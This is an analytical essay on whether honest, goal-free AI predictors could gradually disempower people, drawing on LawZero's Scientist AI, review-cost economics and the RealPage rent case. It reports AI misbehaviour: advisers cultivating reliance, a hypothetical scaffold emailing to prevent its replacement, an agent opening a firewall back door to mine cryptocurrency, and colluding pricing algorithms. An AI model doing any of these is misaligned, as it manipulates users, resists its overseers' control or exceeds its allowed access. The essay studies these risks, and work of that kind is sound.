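# Gradual human disempowerment through AI tools that have no goals

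## What goal-free AI tools are, and what losing control gradually means

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could gradually, and eventually permanently, lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the hypothesis in *Position* (2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They considered AI in general, including systems that take over whole jobs. A narrower question is whether this could happen with AI that only predicts and advises, and never pursues goals of its own.

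Suppose officials in a finance ministry ask a forecasting system how a new tax would affect employment. In the first year they compare its answer with their own economists' estimate. The system's forecast is closer that year and the next. Ten years on, the economists have moved to other posts, and the officials start the budget from whichever option has the best forecast. A furniture company comes to rely on forecasts in the same way, first for demand, then for prices, then for choosing designs, partly because its competitors already do. A couple ask a system which school would suit their daughter and whether to take a job in another city, and after some years they would feel reckless not asking. None of the forecasts is slanted, and nearly all of them are right. Everyone remains free to ignore them, so it is not obvious whether anyone has lost control of anything.

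It matters that the forecasts are accurate and honest, because harm from bad or deceptive forecasts would be easy to explain, and better forecasts would fix it. The case is harder when the tools work as promised.

### Tools without goals

The most developed account of such a tool comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a team working on a system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an aid to human researchers and as a guardrail that checks the actions that AI agents propose. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true, given the evidence and the question. In LawZero's example, the predictor gives a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

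*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) splits agency into three properties, each a matter of degree, to explain what a goal-free system lacks. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A system is an agent to the extent that it has all three properties, and LawZero wants systems with as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and no goals.

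Goal-directedness is the hardest of these terms to define. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate it with two classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes. The first learns by log likelihood, a score for how much probability the program gave to what turned out to be the case. It has no goal in their sense, since it scores best by reporting the frequencies in the data. The second learns from the same data, but its designers count every case of one class double, which gives it a preference. If a tenth of the scans with a certain appearance show a tumour, the first classifier's best answer is 10 per cent. With tumours counted double, the second's best answer is about 18 per cent (for a true frequency p it is 2p/(1 + p)). The designers may have had good reason to think a missed tumour worse than a false alarm, but the output now reflects that judgement, and a doctor who reads it as a probability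 will overestimate the chance of a tumour.

The doubled weight tilts an answer regardless of what happens after the answer is given. LawZero worries more about training that takes those effects into account. Its remedy is consequence invariance, which means that no signal about the effects of a system's outputs ever shapes the system. Chat assistants don't meet this condition, because their developers reward answers that people like, and a person's liking an answer is one of its effects. *The Case for Scientist AI* traces the flattery of present models to this kind of training. Rewarding a predictor for being right about events it can influence would also violate consequence invariance. LawZero compares this to a footballer who plays for Brazil, forecasts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the match. Scientist AI is therefore meant to learn from a fixed set of past data, and its developers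 are not allowed to choose between two saved versions based on how well each did after release.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also defines the property mathematically. Let σ be any reshuffling of the possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probabilities the predictor starts from. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every such σ, where x is the context and y is the statement whose probability Q gives. This means that if two futures that started out equally likely are swapped, the predictor's answers about them are swapped too.

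Their toy example makes this less abstract. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast itself shifts the odds of an upward move, anywhere between a quarter and three quarters. A predictor with a fondness for +5 could forecast "up" whenever the number was below 5 and "down" whenever it was above, and so walk it there. The symmetry between up and down rules this out, because any pull towards +5 on one side has to come with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. There is a gap, which Bengio and colleagues point out: zero is its own mirror image, so a predictor could still herd the number to zero and satisfy the definition. They also concede that the requirement is hard to test from outside. (Real forecasts shift real odds as well, and the design deals with that by treating each released answer as an intervention in the world it models.)

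A goal-free tool is an AI system that outputs predictions, explanations or advice and has no preference about what happens as a result. It can give advice without having a goal because the reader supplies one. For example, a prediction that one tax would probably eliminate 20,000 jobs and another 5,000 becomes advice when the reader wants to save jobs.

Nobody has yet built a goal-free tool that rivals the leading models. Robert Wiblin, summarising his 2026 interview with Bengio for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, puts LawZero's philanthropic funding at about $35 million and the cost of a frontier-scale version in the billions. Whether training can produce a very capable system with no goals is an open technical question, but we can assume that it can and study what would happen to society.

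### What the safety argument leaves out

LawZero's 2026 argument does not answer the social question, though readers could easily think it does. Its central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor to at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors that fit the data about equally well, and the second is the factor by which training could raise that share.

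Bengio and colleagues expect the product to be tiny because the harms they consider would require a great many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that vets a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users over 100 delicate turns each, it would have to misjudge the risk in the same direction 10,000 times. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale. Neither of the two numbers in the theorem can be computed directly in practice.

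The theorem limits only harm that arises from the predictor's own hidden goals. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate harmful use of an honest predictor, or the safety of agentic scaffolds, which are programs that call the predictor and act on its answers. It applies to a single predictor, and whether the guarantee holds when several interact is a question for future work. It also does not cover what a society does with the answers. In the ministry example, every number may have been correct. The people, firms and states in this scenario still have goals, and they use the forecasts to pursue them.

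The guardrail in LawZero's design compares the odds of a named harm if an answer is released with the odds if it is withheld, and blocks the answer when the difference is too large. The designers choose the harm, and one of the paper's examples is a concentration of resources in a single actor, so they could presumably name human disempowerment too. But one more employment forecast barely changes the odds of disempowerment. Bengio and colleagues write that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect, and that a developer must check or assume that the total stays within bounds.

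The comparison also treats withholding a forecast as the safe option. That is reasonable in the first year, when the officials can still ask the economists. By the tenth year, withholding a forecast might leave the officials with no other basis for a decision. According to the paper, cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis.

According to Wiblin's summary, Bengio now thinks that catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power may be even more likely than an accidental loss of control, and that technical safety will not solve the concentration of power.

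### How influence could drain away

The argument of Kulveit and colleagues starts from institutions, and it runs through six claims.

1. Large societal systems such as markets and governments serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate human action, such as voting and buying, and the systems' own reliance on human labour and thought.
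3. If that reliance shrinks, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively and widen the gap.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble spreads. Wealth can buy policy, for instance, and policy can then create more wealth.
6. If enough of them drift, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable even to feed and protect themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe.

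The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People exert explicit influence when they vote, strike, or take their custom elsewhere. They have implicit influence because institutions cannot run without them. A government that needs clerks, soldiers and taxpayers has to keep enough of them willing, whatever its constitution says. No large institution has ever been able to do without people, so it is hard to know how much of institutions' good behaviour depends on this implicit influence.

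Claims 2 and 3 are about human participation, and neither requires an AI with goals. If a forecasting system does the thinking that a hundred officials used to do, the ministry needs those officials less. But a predictor replaces thought directly and labour only indirectly, so someone still has to draft the budget and collect the tax.

Claim 4 does not carry over to goal-free tools as it stands, because it involves following an incentive more effectively, which requires an optimiser. Kulveit and colleagues write in their abstract of AI "optimizing these systems more powerfully", and a goal-free tool does not optimise. A weaker version of the claim might carry over. The makers of an addictive game could ask an honest predictor which of forty designs would keep players at the screen longest, and would get a good answer. The company would then be doing the optimising, with better predictions.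 But this version leaves some people firmly in control, so it looks more like power concentration, where a few keep control and most lose it, than like a loss shared by everyone.

Claims 5 and 6 depend on how much of the earlier claims is true. If institutions drift, the links between them described in claim 5 work whether or not AI has goals. The worst ending in claim 6 seems hard to reach if AI only gives advice, because people would still have to act on that advice, and those people would need food.

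*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a partly sympathetic reply to the paper, grants that people might lose power without any AI seeking it, but maintains that such paths "still rely on AI being misaligned". If so, honest tools with no goals should be safe. That conclusion depends on what is supposed to be misaligned. The first three claims are about governments and markets becoming less responsive to human preferences, which could conceivably happen even if every AI system involved did exactly what its users asked. Goal-free tools are a good test of the disagreement because they let us consider the institutions without misaligned AI.

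Kulveit and colleagues also separate two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people live well, maybe better than ever, but have less and less control. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs. The ministry, the company and the couple are candidates only for the first kind, but it can still be serious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and of realistic ways to restore it, and they accept that this could happen while people survive and prosper.

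By their definition, they argue, people who hand over decisions have not lost control as long as they keep the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. People first transfer authority, then gradually lose agency, and finally lose any way back, and each step needs its own argument. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* takes a compatible view. It describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, which many small delegations, often rational ones, can wear down. On this view, the officials have lost little control if they could still decide next year to give employment less weight and clean rivers more, and then change the budget to match.

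*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* objects that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technical progress and leave out how technology is embedded in society. Unions strike, courts demand reasons, and professions defend their training. This resistance may not stop the process, but anyone who claims that it would not needs to give evidence, and needs stronger evidence when everyone is free to ignore the tools.

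### What counts as evidence

Strong goal-free tools do not exist yet, so the evidence has to come from other systems. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 differ from such tools in an important way, because they work as agents and their developers train them partly on human approval. Studies of these systems apply to goal-free tools only where the effect comes from human behaviour. For example, a finding would apply if people stop checking answers because the answers are usually right, but not if they stop because the system flatters them. A single study often includes both effects.

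A model by Adam Oberman of LawZero shows how the rule works. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, lets ε stand for the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows an AI adviser, and has it change from one round to the next:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly a message builds it. An adviser rewarded for the user's approval will, if it gives enough weight to future reward, sacrifice a little helpfulness now to build reliance that brings more reward later. In Oberman's worked example, it does this in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen.

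That result concerns an incentive that goal-free tools lack, so it does not apply to them. In the equations, a tool that merely answers has η = 0, and reliance on it fades or at most stays level. Yet in Oberman's own illustration, a driver asks an assistant for directions, finds it usually right, stops checking, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. The assistant does not flatter the driver, and an honest predictor could change the driver's habits just as well. Oberman adds that unaided skill decays with disuse "with no oracle incentive needed", but leaves this decay out of the model. The parts of the paper that do apply to goal-free tools are, so far, only the driver example and the remark about disuse, neither of which its theorems cover.

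*Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, is harder to apply to goal-free tools. It found people treating the assistant as an authority, and assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that users then seemed to follow word for word. People defer to sources that seem to know better, so they might well defer to a predictor too. But these assistants had learned to please users, and the conversations alone don't show how much of the deference the assistants invited. The study also reports that the potential for disempowerment grew over time in user feedback data, but the causes are uncertain, so this finding is weak evidence either way.

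The study also uses a different definition of disempowerment, which depends partly on how inaccurate people's beliefs about reality are. An accurate forecasting system would make the finance ministry officials' beliefs more accurate, so by that part of the measure they would be gaining power every year.

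## How competition turns advice into delegated decisions

At the furniture company, a buyer orders timber every Monday. In the first year she consults the demand forecast, rings a few shops and fills in the order herself. The next year the software fills in the order, and she has until noon to change it. Eventually she has other things to do on Mondays, and the order goes out at noon whether or not she has reviewed it. She can still object, but agreeing with the software now takes no work, when it used to take about as much as disagreeing.

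Even a company with no competitors could stop checking its AI tools' advice, because checking takes time and finds fewer errors as the forecasts improve. Competition adds another reason to stop, because rivals that have stopped gain an advantage. Competitive delegation means handing decisions to tools for this second reason.

### When checking stops paying

A firm that counts only its own costs gains by reviewing a recommendation as long as

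e × s × L > c

Here e is the tool's error rate, s is the chance that a reviewer catches an error, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of the review, including delay. Suppose the tool is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the reviewer catches 60 per cent of its errors, and each missed error costs $10,000. A review then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $300 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs $100.

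A few years later the tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The reviewer now catches only 40 per cent of the errors, since the remaining ones are subtler and she has had less practice. A review saves 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = $40 and still costs $100, so the firm stops reviewing. The drop in the reviewer's catch rate can be enough by itself to make review unprofitable. With an error rate of 2 per cent, a review is worth $120 if she catches 60 per cent of errors and $80 if she catches 40 per cent.

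Even with the better tool and the weaker reviewer, checking pays for any decision where an error would cost more than $25,000. We should therefore expect firms to stop checking timber orders long before they stop checking decisions about where to build a factory.

The firm's L also leaves out the losses that errors cause everyone else. If each error costs the firm $10,000 and its customers another $20,000, a review by the weaker reviewer saves $120 in total, which is more than the review costs, but the firm counts only the $40 that it saves itself.

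The test is also hard to keep applying in practice, because a firm learns its tool's error rate by checking. Once it stops, it can't tell whether the rate is still 1 per cent, or when checking would be worth the money again. Reviewing one recommendation in twenty would cost about $5 per recommendation and largely solve this, so a sensible firm would probably keep reviewing some.

Whether the test rules out review of a tool that is almost never wrong depends on what counts as an error. A recommendation combines a forecast with a target that somebody chose, and the target can become outdated even if every forecast comes true. The buyer might fully accept the demand forecast and still think the company should pay more for timber from better-managed forests. A firm that counts only false forecasts as errors will conclude that it no longer needs the buyer, although nobody else was asking whether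 the target still made sense.

### A game between two rivals

The table below adds a competitor. Its payoffs are illustrative, not estimates from any market. In each cell, the first number is our firm's profit and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival reviews | Rival skips review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm reviews** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **Firm skips review** | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

If the rival reviews, our firm earns 13 by skipping and 10 by reviewing. If the rival skips, our firm earns 8 by skipping and 5 by reviewing. Skipping earns more in both cases. The rival faces the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms skip and earn 8 each, although each would earn 10 if both reviewed.

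In the table, skipping review adds 3 to a firm's own profit, because the firm decides faster and pays no reviewers, and takes 5 from its rival, which loses customers to the faster firm. When both skip, each gains 3 and loses 5, a net loss of 2. A penalty of 4 for skipping makes reviewing more profitable whatever the rival does. A firm that skips then earns 9 instead of 10 if its rival reviews, and 4 instead of 5 if its rival skips. Any penalty above 3 would have the same effect.

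Whether a real market resembles this game depends a lot on the speed advantage. A share trader who waits an hour for a second opinion may lose the whole trade, but a company choosing next year's sofas loses very little by waiting. If customers don't mind the wait, skipping may not raise profit at all once the firm has paid for its extra errors. It also depends on whether the faster firm takes business from its rival or creates new business. If skipping added 3 to a firm's profit and took only 2 from its rival's, both firms would earn 11 by skipping and would be right to do so.

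The number of rivals has a less obvious effect. Suppose there are six firms, and each one that skips still takes 5 in total from the others. Each of the others loses only 1, which it may not even notice, but when all six skip they are back at 8 each. Two firms that meet again and again have a better chance of holding back, since each can threaten to skip for good if the other does. In the two-firm game this threat works if each firm values a dollar in the next round at 60 cents or more today. It works less well in a crowd, where nobody can easily see who stopped reviewing. (Whether whole countries or industries could agree to stop is a harder question.)

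Liability can supply the penalty, but enforcement is imperfect. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 12, whereas a certain penalty would only have to exceed 3. A law requiring a person to sign every decision may also achieve little, because that person can sign without reading. The law would have to reward a high s, but inspectors can check a signature much more easily than they can check attention.

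The payoffs are profits, which don't include the influence people lose when they stop deciding. In the version where both firms earn 11, customers might be happy too, and nobody in the market would have a reason to object. People could give up a lot of control in such a market without any dilemma, so delegation may be harmful even when it is profitable for everyone.

### Keeping pace

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give a fuller version of their argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which names four pressures towards adopting AI. The first is competition, which is the pressure in the game. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that give it up. The second is scalability, since an expert takes years to train and a program needs only computing power to copy. The third is gaps in governance, because employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules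 for people but face few such requirements for AI. Fourth, firms and workers may stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment.

All four would affect the review test. The cost of a reviewer's time stays high or rises while the cost of one more forecast falls, and if fewer people train for the work, s eventually falls too. But Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure how fast oversight disappears in any market. Their claim that careful firms could become uncompetitive also assumes a large speed advantage, which only some industries have.

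In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) add a feedback loop that they call "self-reinforcing dependence". Once AI-managed operations set the pace, competitors need more AI merely to keep up, which raises the pace again. The review test covers this because c, the cost of review, includes delay. For the early tool with its 5 per cent error rate, review saves $300 and costs $100, assuming that rivals also take a day to decide. If they start to answer customers within the hour, a day's delay loses orders, and c might rise to $350. Review would then cost more than it saves, so the firm would stop checking the tool even though it had not improved.

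I think this is the most important thing competition adds, because it removes review even where review catches many errors. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe later stages in which AI supervises departments and runs supply chains, which a tool that only answers questions can't do. They offer no data on the loop, and it has limits, since rivals will stop speeding up when they gain nothing from answering faster than customers want.

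Both papers mostly describe scenarios in which AI replaces people. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with AI assistants, argues that people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they have to compete with autonomous systems. If those teams are more efficient, they could displace people who work unaided, even when the teams' work expresses human values less faithfully. In that case, economically and culturally important work would drift from human values while humans were still doing it.

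This is the version of the argument that matters for goal-free tools, because a tool that only advises has its effects through the people who use it. One furniture designer might draw chairs she thinks are beautiful, while another asks a predictor which of his sketches will sell and draws more of those. If the second designer outsells the first, shops will fill with his chairs, which he may not like much himself. This is plausible, but the study's conversations don't test it, because they include no unaided competitors and no record of who won.

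One objection is that markets have always favoured designers who draw what sells, and that what sells is what customers want. If so, the predictor serves customers better, and the designer has lost only a privilege. This objection has some force for products like chairs, but less when the buyer is not the person affected, as when a landlord buys software that sets a tenant's rent.

### Landlords and the "accept" button

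Some landlords in the United States follow rent recommendations from software while competing for tenants. The largest supplier of this software is RealPage. Its newest product uses three models, according to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat, and two predict how likely an existing tenant is to renew. Other code combines these predictions with more data to recommend a rent, and the landlord decides whether to charge it.

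The models are therefore fairly close to a goal-free tool. Their designers trained them to predict what tenants do, and the aim of making money comes from the landlords and from the code around the models. (The match isn't perfect. The models presumably learned partly from leases that earlier recommendations had priced, so the effects of past outputs entered the data.)

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected by hand the dates when management companies adopted pricing software. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used it, as did all of the twenty largest management companies. They also reproduce a screen that shows the property manager the day's recommendations and two options, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates". Managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90 per cent of the recommended rents, but this figure is weak evidence because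 it is second-hand, from the news organisation ProPublica, and disputed.

The government's complaint, available on the federal documents site GovInfo, alleges that RealPage made accepting easy and declining slow, and that it pushed clients towards a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. If so, RealPage was deliberately raising c, the time and effort that review takes. The three stages at the furniture company correspond quite closely to a suggested rent, an "accept" button and an automatic setting.

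An acceptance rate of 80 or 90 per cent could mean that managers had stopped thinking about the rents, or equally that they thought about every one and usually agreed. In the first example of the review test, where the tool was wrong 5 per cent of the time and the reviewer caught 60 per cent of errors, a good reviewer would override only 3 recommendations in 100. If managers really changed 10 to 20 in 100, perhaps the software was often wrong, or perhaps the managers spoiled good recommendations or wanted something the software did not take into account, such as keeping a reliable tenant.

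A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because a careful reviewer with an excellent tool may change as few recommendations as someone who clicks "accept" without looking. A firm could distinguish them, and measure s directly, by slipping a few deliberately bad recommendations into the queue and counting how many the staff change. Without such a test, a falling or stable override rate is weak evidence of whether people have kept control.

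People also hand over decisions for reasons other than competition. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million consumer conversations and found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. It was more common in personal matters such as relationships, where people have no faster rival to keep up with. These conversations are weak evidence of how staff behave at work, and the assistants had learned to please their users. Still, if only competition drove delegation, we would not expect this pattern.

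### What the software did to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings that used the software with similar buildings in the same city that didn't use it. During the 2008 to 2010 recession, users charged lower rents and filled more flats. During the 2014 to 2016 recovery, they charged more and filled fewer. The recession result is good evidence that the software helped landlords respond to the market, since landlords who were only colluding would not have cut rents faster than everyone else.

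The recovery is harder to interpret, because responsive pricing and coordinated pricing would both raise rents in a boom. The economists therefore compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same software, its users charged more and had more empty flats. Responsive pricing alone can't explain that combination, though unobserved costs could. They then built a model of rental demand in ten cities and tested whether prices better fitted landlords maximising their own profits or their joint profits. Joint profit fitted better among users of the same software, but not between users of different software.

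Their paper estimates the resulting increase at $25 a month per flat across 4.2 million flats. It gives the yearly total as about $1.5 billion, although those figures work out to $1.26 billion. Slides that Calder-Wang and Kim presented six days later put the increase at $53 a month. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination and estimated it at an average of $70 a month in 2023, or $3.8 billion in all, according to *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026). All three monthly estimates indicate that coordination raised rents, but the highest is almost three times the lowest.

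Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the code and don't claim to know how software that predicts tenants' behaviour could lead to coordinated prices, but they identify an important ambiguity in its forecasts. A landlord who asks how many tenants a 1 per cent rent increase would drive away could get two different answers. If only that building raises its rent, tenants can move next door, and in the ten-city model the typical building loses about 3.3 per cent of its demand. If every building raises its rent, there is no cheaper flat next door, and total demand falls by only 1.3 per cent. Both forecasts can be accurate and made in good faith, but all the landlords who set rents by the second will charge more than they would have using the first.

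Pricing algorithms that learn by reward are different. Such an algorithm tries a price, observes the profit and shifts towards whatever earned more, so the effects of its outputs shape it, which consequence invariance forbids. Economists have shown in simulations that these algorithms can learn to collude without being told to. Calder-Wang and Kim also cite work by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) on German petrol stations, where prices rose after stations adopted pricing software in markets with two stations but not in markets with one. That result bears on goal-free tools only if the software predicted demand and did not learn from profit. But other research found that simple programs that react to a rival's price by a fixed rule, without learning, can also raise prices.

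The rental market fits the delegation game badly. Both firms end up poorer in the game, but landlords who followed the same software seem to have ended up richer at tenants' expense, which looks like a case of power concentration. Landlords who refused the software did not disappear either. The owners of three-quarters of the buildings had not adopted it by 2019, some fourteen years after it became available, and a landlord without it can also raise rents when competitors do. The case supports the idea that competing firms will follow a shared tool's recommendations much more than the idea that competition forces them to.

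### What the lawsuits changed

Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settling companies deny wrongdoing. The court had not decided who was right, according to the official notice to tenants, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

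The Department of Justice sued separately in 2024 and settled with RealPage in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages and admitted nothing (Fortune, 2025), and a North Carolina judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). Nine states are still suing RealPage, and around the start of October 2026 a court refused to dismiss their case (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). New York banned landlords from using technology to fix rents. RealPage won a preliminary injunction against that law, and the state has asked a court to overturn the injunction (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*).

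The federal settlement mostly concerns data. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' confidential information when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on that information only if the information is at least a year old and does not come from active leases. Some terms also address review. RealPage may not make it harder for a landlord to reject a recommendation, and an independent monitor will check compliance for three years. The settlement should lower c in the review test.

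The settlement does not require anyone to review recommended rents. Automatic acceptance remains legal as long as each landlord chooses its own limits, so a company can set them once and never look at a recommendation again. This is consistent with the purpose of antitrust law, which is to protect tenants from coordinated prices rather than to regulate whether a person or a program chooses the rent. A landlord who follows honest forecasts built on permitted data, and stops checking them because they are good, complies with the settlement.

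## Whether tools wired to actions remain free of goals

When a landlord turns on automatic acceptance in rent-setting software, a forecast about tenants determines the rent without anyone reading it. The models behind the forecast haven't changed, but the system now behaves much like a pricing agent. The software may have gained a goal, or it may be carrying out the landlord's goal with fewer people involved.

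### Building an agent out of a predictor

Suppose the furniture company wants to automate how it stocks dining chairs. A programmer adds a scaffold that queries the company's predictor and acts on the answers. Every Monday the scaffold runs five steps.

1. It lists the possible actions, which are to order 0, 40 or 80 chairs.
2. For each action, it queries the predictor for the probability of each outcome, here the number of chairs that customers will want that week.
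3. It scores every outcome with a formula that the programmer wrote, and averages the scores using the probabilities.
4. It sends the supplier the order with the highest average.
5. It records the week's sales, adds them to the context for the next queries, and starts again.

In symbols, the scaffold picks the action

a* = argmax over a of E[U | do(a), x]

where x is the context, U is the programmer's formula, and E[U | do(a), x] is the sum over outcomes y of Q(y | do(a), x) × U(a, y). The predictor supplies only Q.

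The term do(a) means that the scaffold sets the action itself, rather than learning that somebody took it. In the company's records, large orders tend to come before busy weeks because managers ordered more when they expected a rush. Learning that a manager has ordered 80 chairs is therefore a reason to forecast higher demand. But ordering 80 chairs doesn't bring in customers, so the scaffold needs the probabilities that would hold if it placed the order regardless of what any manager expected.

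Suppose the warehouse has 20 chairs left, each chair sold earns $30, and each unsold chair costs $10 to store. The predictor gives the same probabilities for any order size: 0.3 that customers will want 20 chairs, 0.5 that they will want 60, and 0.2 that they will want 100.

| Order | Profit if demand is 20 | Profit if demand is 60 | Profit if demand is 100 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
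| 0 chairs | $600 | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| 40 chairs | $200 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,320 |
| 80 chairs | −$200 | $1,400 | $3,000 | $1,240 |

The scaffold orders 40 chairs. Then the sales manager complains that customers are going home without chairs, and the programmer adds a $15 cost for each chair a customer wanted and couldn't buy. Ordering 40 now scores $1,200, while ordering 80 still scores $1,240, so the scaffold orders 80. The company has changed what the system pursues without changing the predictor or its probabilities, so the goal must have been in the scaffold, where people put it.

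Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that Scientist AI, their proposed system without goals, could be turned into an agent. Someone could ask it what to do to achieve a goal, and keep telling it what they observe after each action.

The chair scaffold is harmless mainly because it has three possible actions and its formula covers only one week. Suppose the programmer lets it send emails and changes the formula to profit over five years. One possible action might now be an email urging the managing director not to replace the software. If the predictor honestly estimates that profits would be higher after such an email, the scaffold sends it, even though nobody wrote self-preservation into the formula and the predictor has no preference for it. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical work arguing that self-preservation and power-seeking are useful for almost any goal. If that is right, an honest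 predictor inside a goal-directed loop will tend to identify such strategies.

### Who supplies the goal

Advice, automation and acquired aims are three different arrangements. With advice, a person reads the forecast and decides what to do. With automation, a scaffold acts on an objective that people wrote, as in the warehouse. A system with acquired aims pursues an objective that nobody wrote.

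LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes automation from acquired aims using the terms explicit and implicit agency. Explicit agency is a visible loop that engineers build around a model, while implicit agency consists of drives that emerge from training. One of the paper's examples is a December 2025 report by Alibaba researchers that one of their AI agents had opened a back door in the company's firewall and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

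In the strict version of the scenario, the tools never pursue goals and only give people advice. A tool that acquires goals clearly falls outside this version, but it is harder to say whether a tool that carries out actions automatically does too.

One could say that the automated warehouse still uses a goal-free tool. The goal belongs to the company, anyone who can read the code can find it, and it can be changed by editing one line. The company has delegated some arithmetic, as a householder does with a thermostat. But one could also say that the whole system is an agent, even if its parts are not. It has LawZero's three ingredients of agency: intelligence from the predictor, affordances from the connection to the supplier, and a goal from the formula. Fornasiere and colleagues themselves write that scaffolding can easily make a predictive language model goal-directed.

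For the chair orders, it matters little whether the system is called a tool or an agent. "Agent" seems the better description of the version with emails and a five-year horizon, because the people who wrote the formula can no longer guess what the system will do to satisfy it. Anyone arguing that goal-free tools could disempower people should avoid relying on automation, because a critic could accept the whole argument and reply that it was about agents.

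Automation could also lead to acquired aims if its users decide which predictor to keep based on results. Bengio and colleagues let later versions of Scientist AI learn from records of what happened after earlier answers, but consequence invariance rules out choosing a predictor by its results. The furniture company doesn't have to follow that rule. If it tries two suppliers' predictors for a year each and keeps the more profitable one, it is selecting by consequences. Usually this would just favor accuracy. But where a forecast influences the result, it could favor a predictor whose errors happened to be profitable, even if no developer intended this.

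### Moves and classifications

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. A developer could train a program only to classify chess moves by quality. The commenter argued that the only difference between this program and an agent is whether somebody labels its outputs "classifications" or "moves".

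*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a Google DeepMind project, describes something very close to this. Researchers took ten million games from the chess site Lichess and used Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to estimate the value of every legal move in each position. They then trained neural networks to predict these values, about 15 billion in all. The largest networks played at grandmaster level without explicitly searching through future moves, with a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. Turning such a network into a player takes one instruction, to play the move with the highest predicted value, and changing "highest" to "lowest" would make the same network play to lose.

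The example is awkward for LawZero, which uses a chess engine to illustrate a goal-directed system. LawZero's answer is to look at the training signal. Consequence invariance lets a predictor learn what an action would lead to, as long as the effects of its own answers never influence its training. By this test the chess network has no goal, because it was trained to match Stockfish's evaluations and was not rewarded for winning. It gives a queen sacrifice the same value whether its owner plans to play the move or avoid it.

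A reply in the same thread, which its writer distinguished from Bengio's own views, treats this as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a system that takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's share price will almost certainly be a powerful agent if it becomes competent. Current language models also learn from outcomes, but over much shorter stretches. At the other extreme, each output is scored directly, without regard to its effects, so an agent is much less likely to emerge. The writer concedes that someone could still produce an agent by training a model to copy a strongly goal-directed system, but calls such cases unrepresentative. The chess network is close to such a case because it learned its values from an engine built to win.

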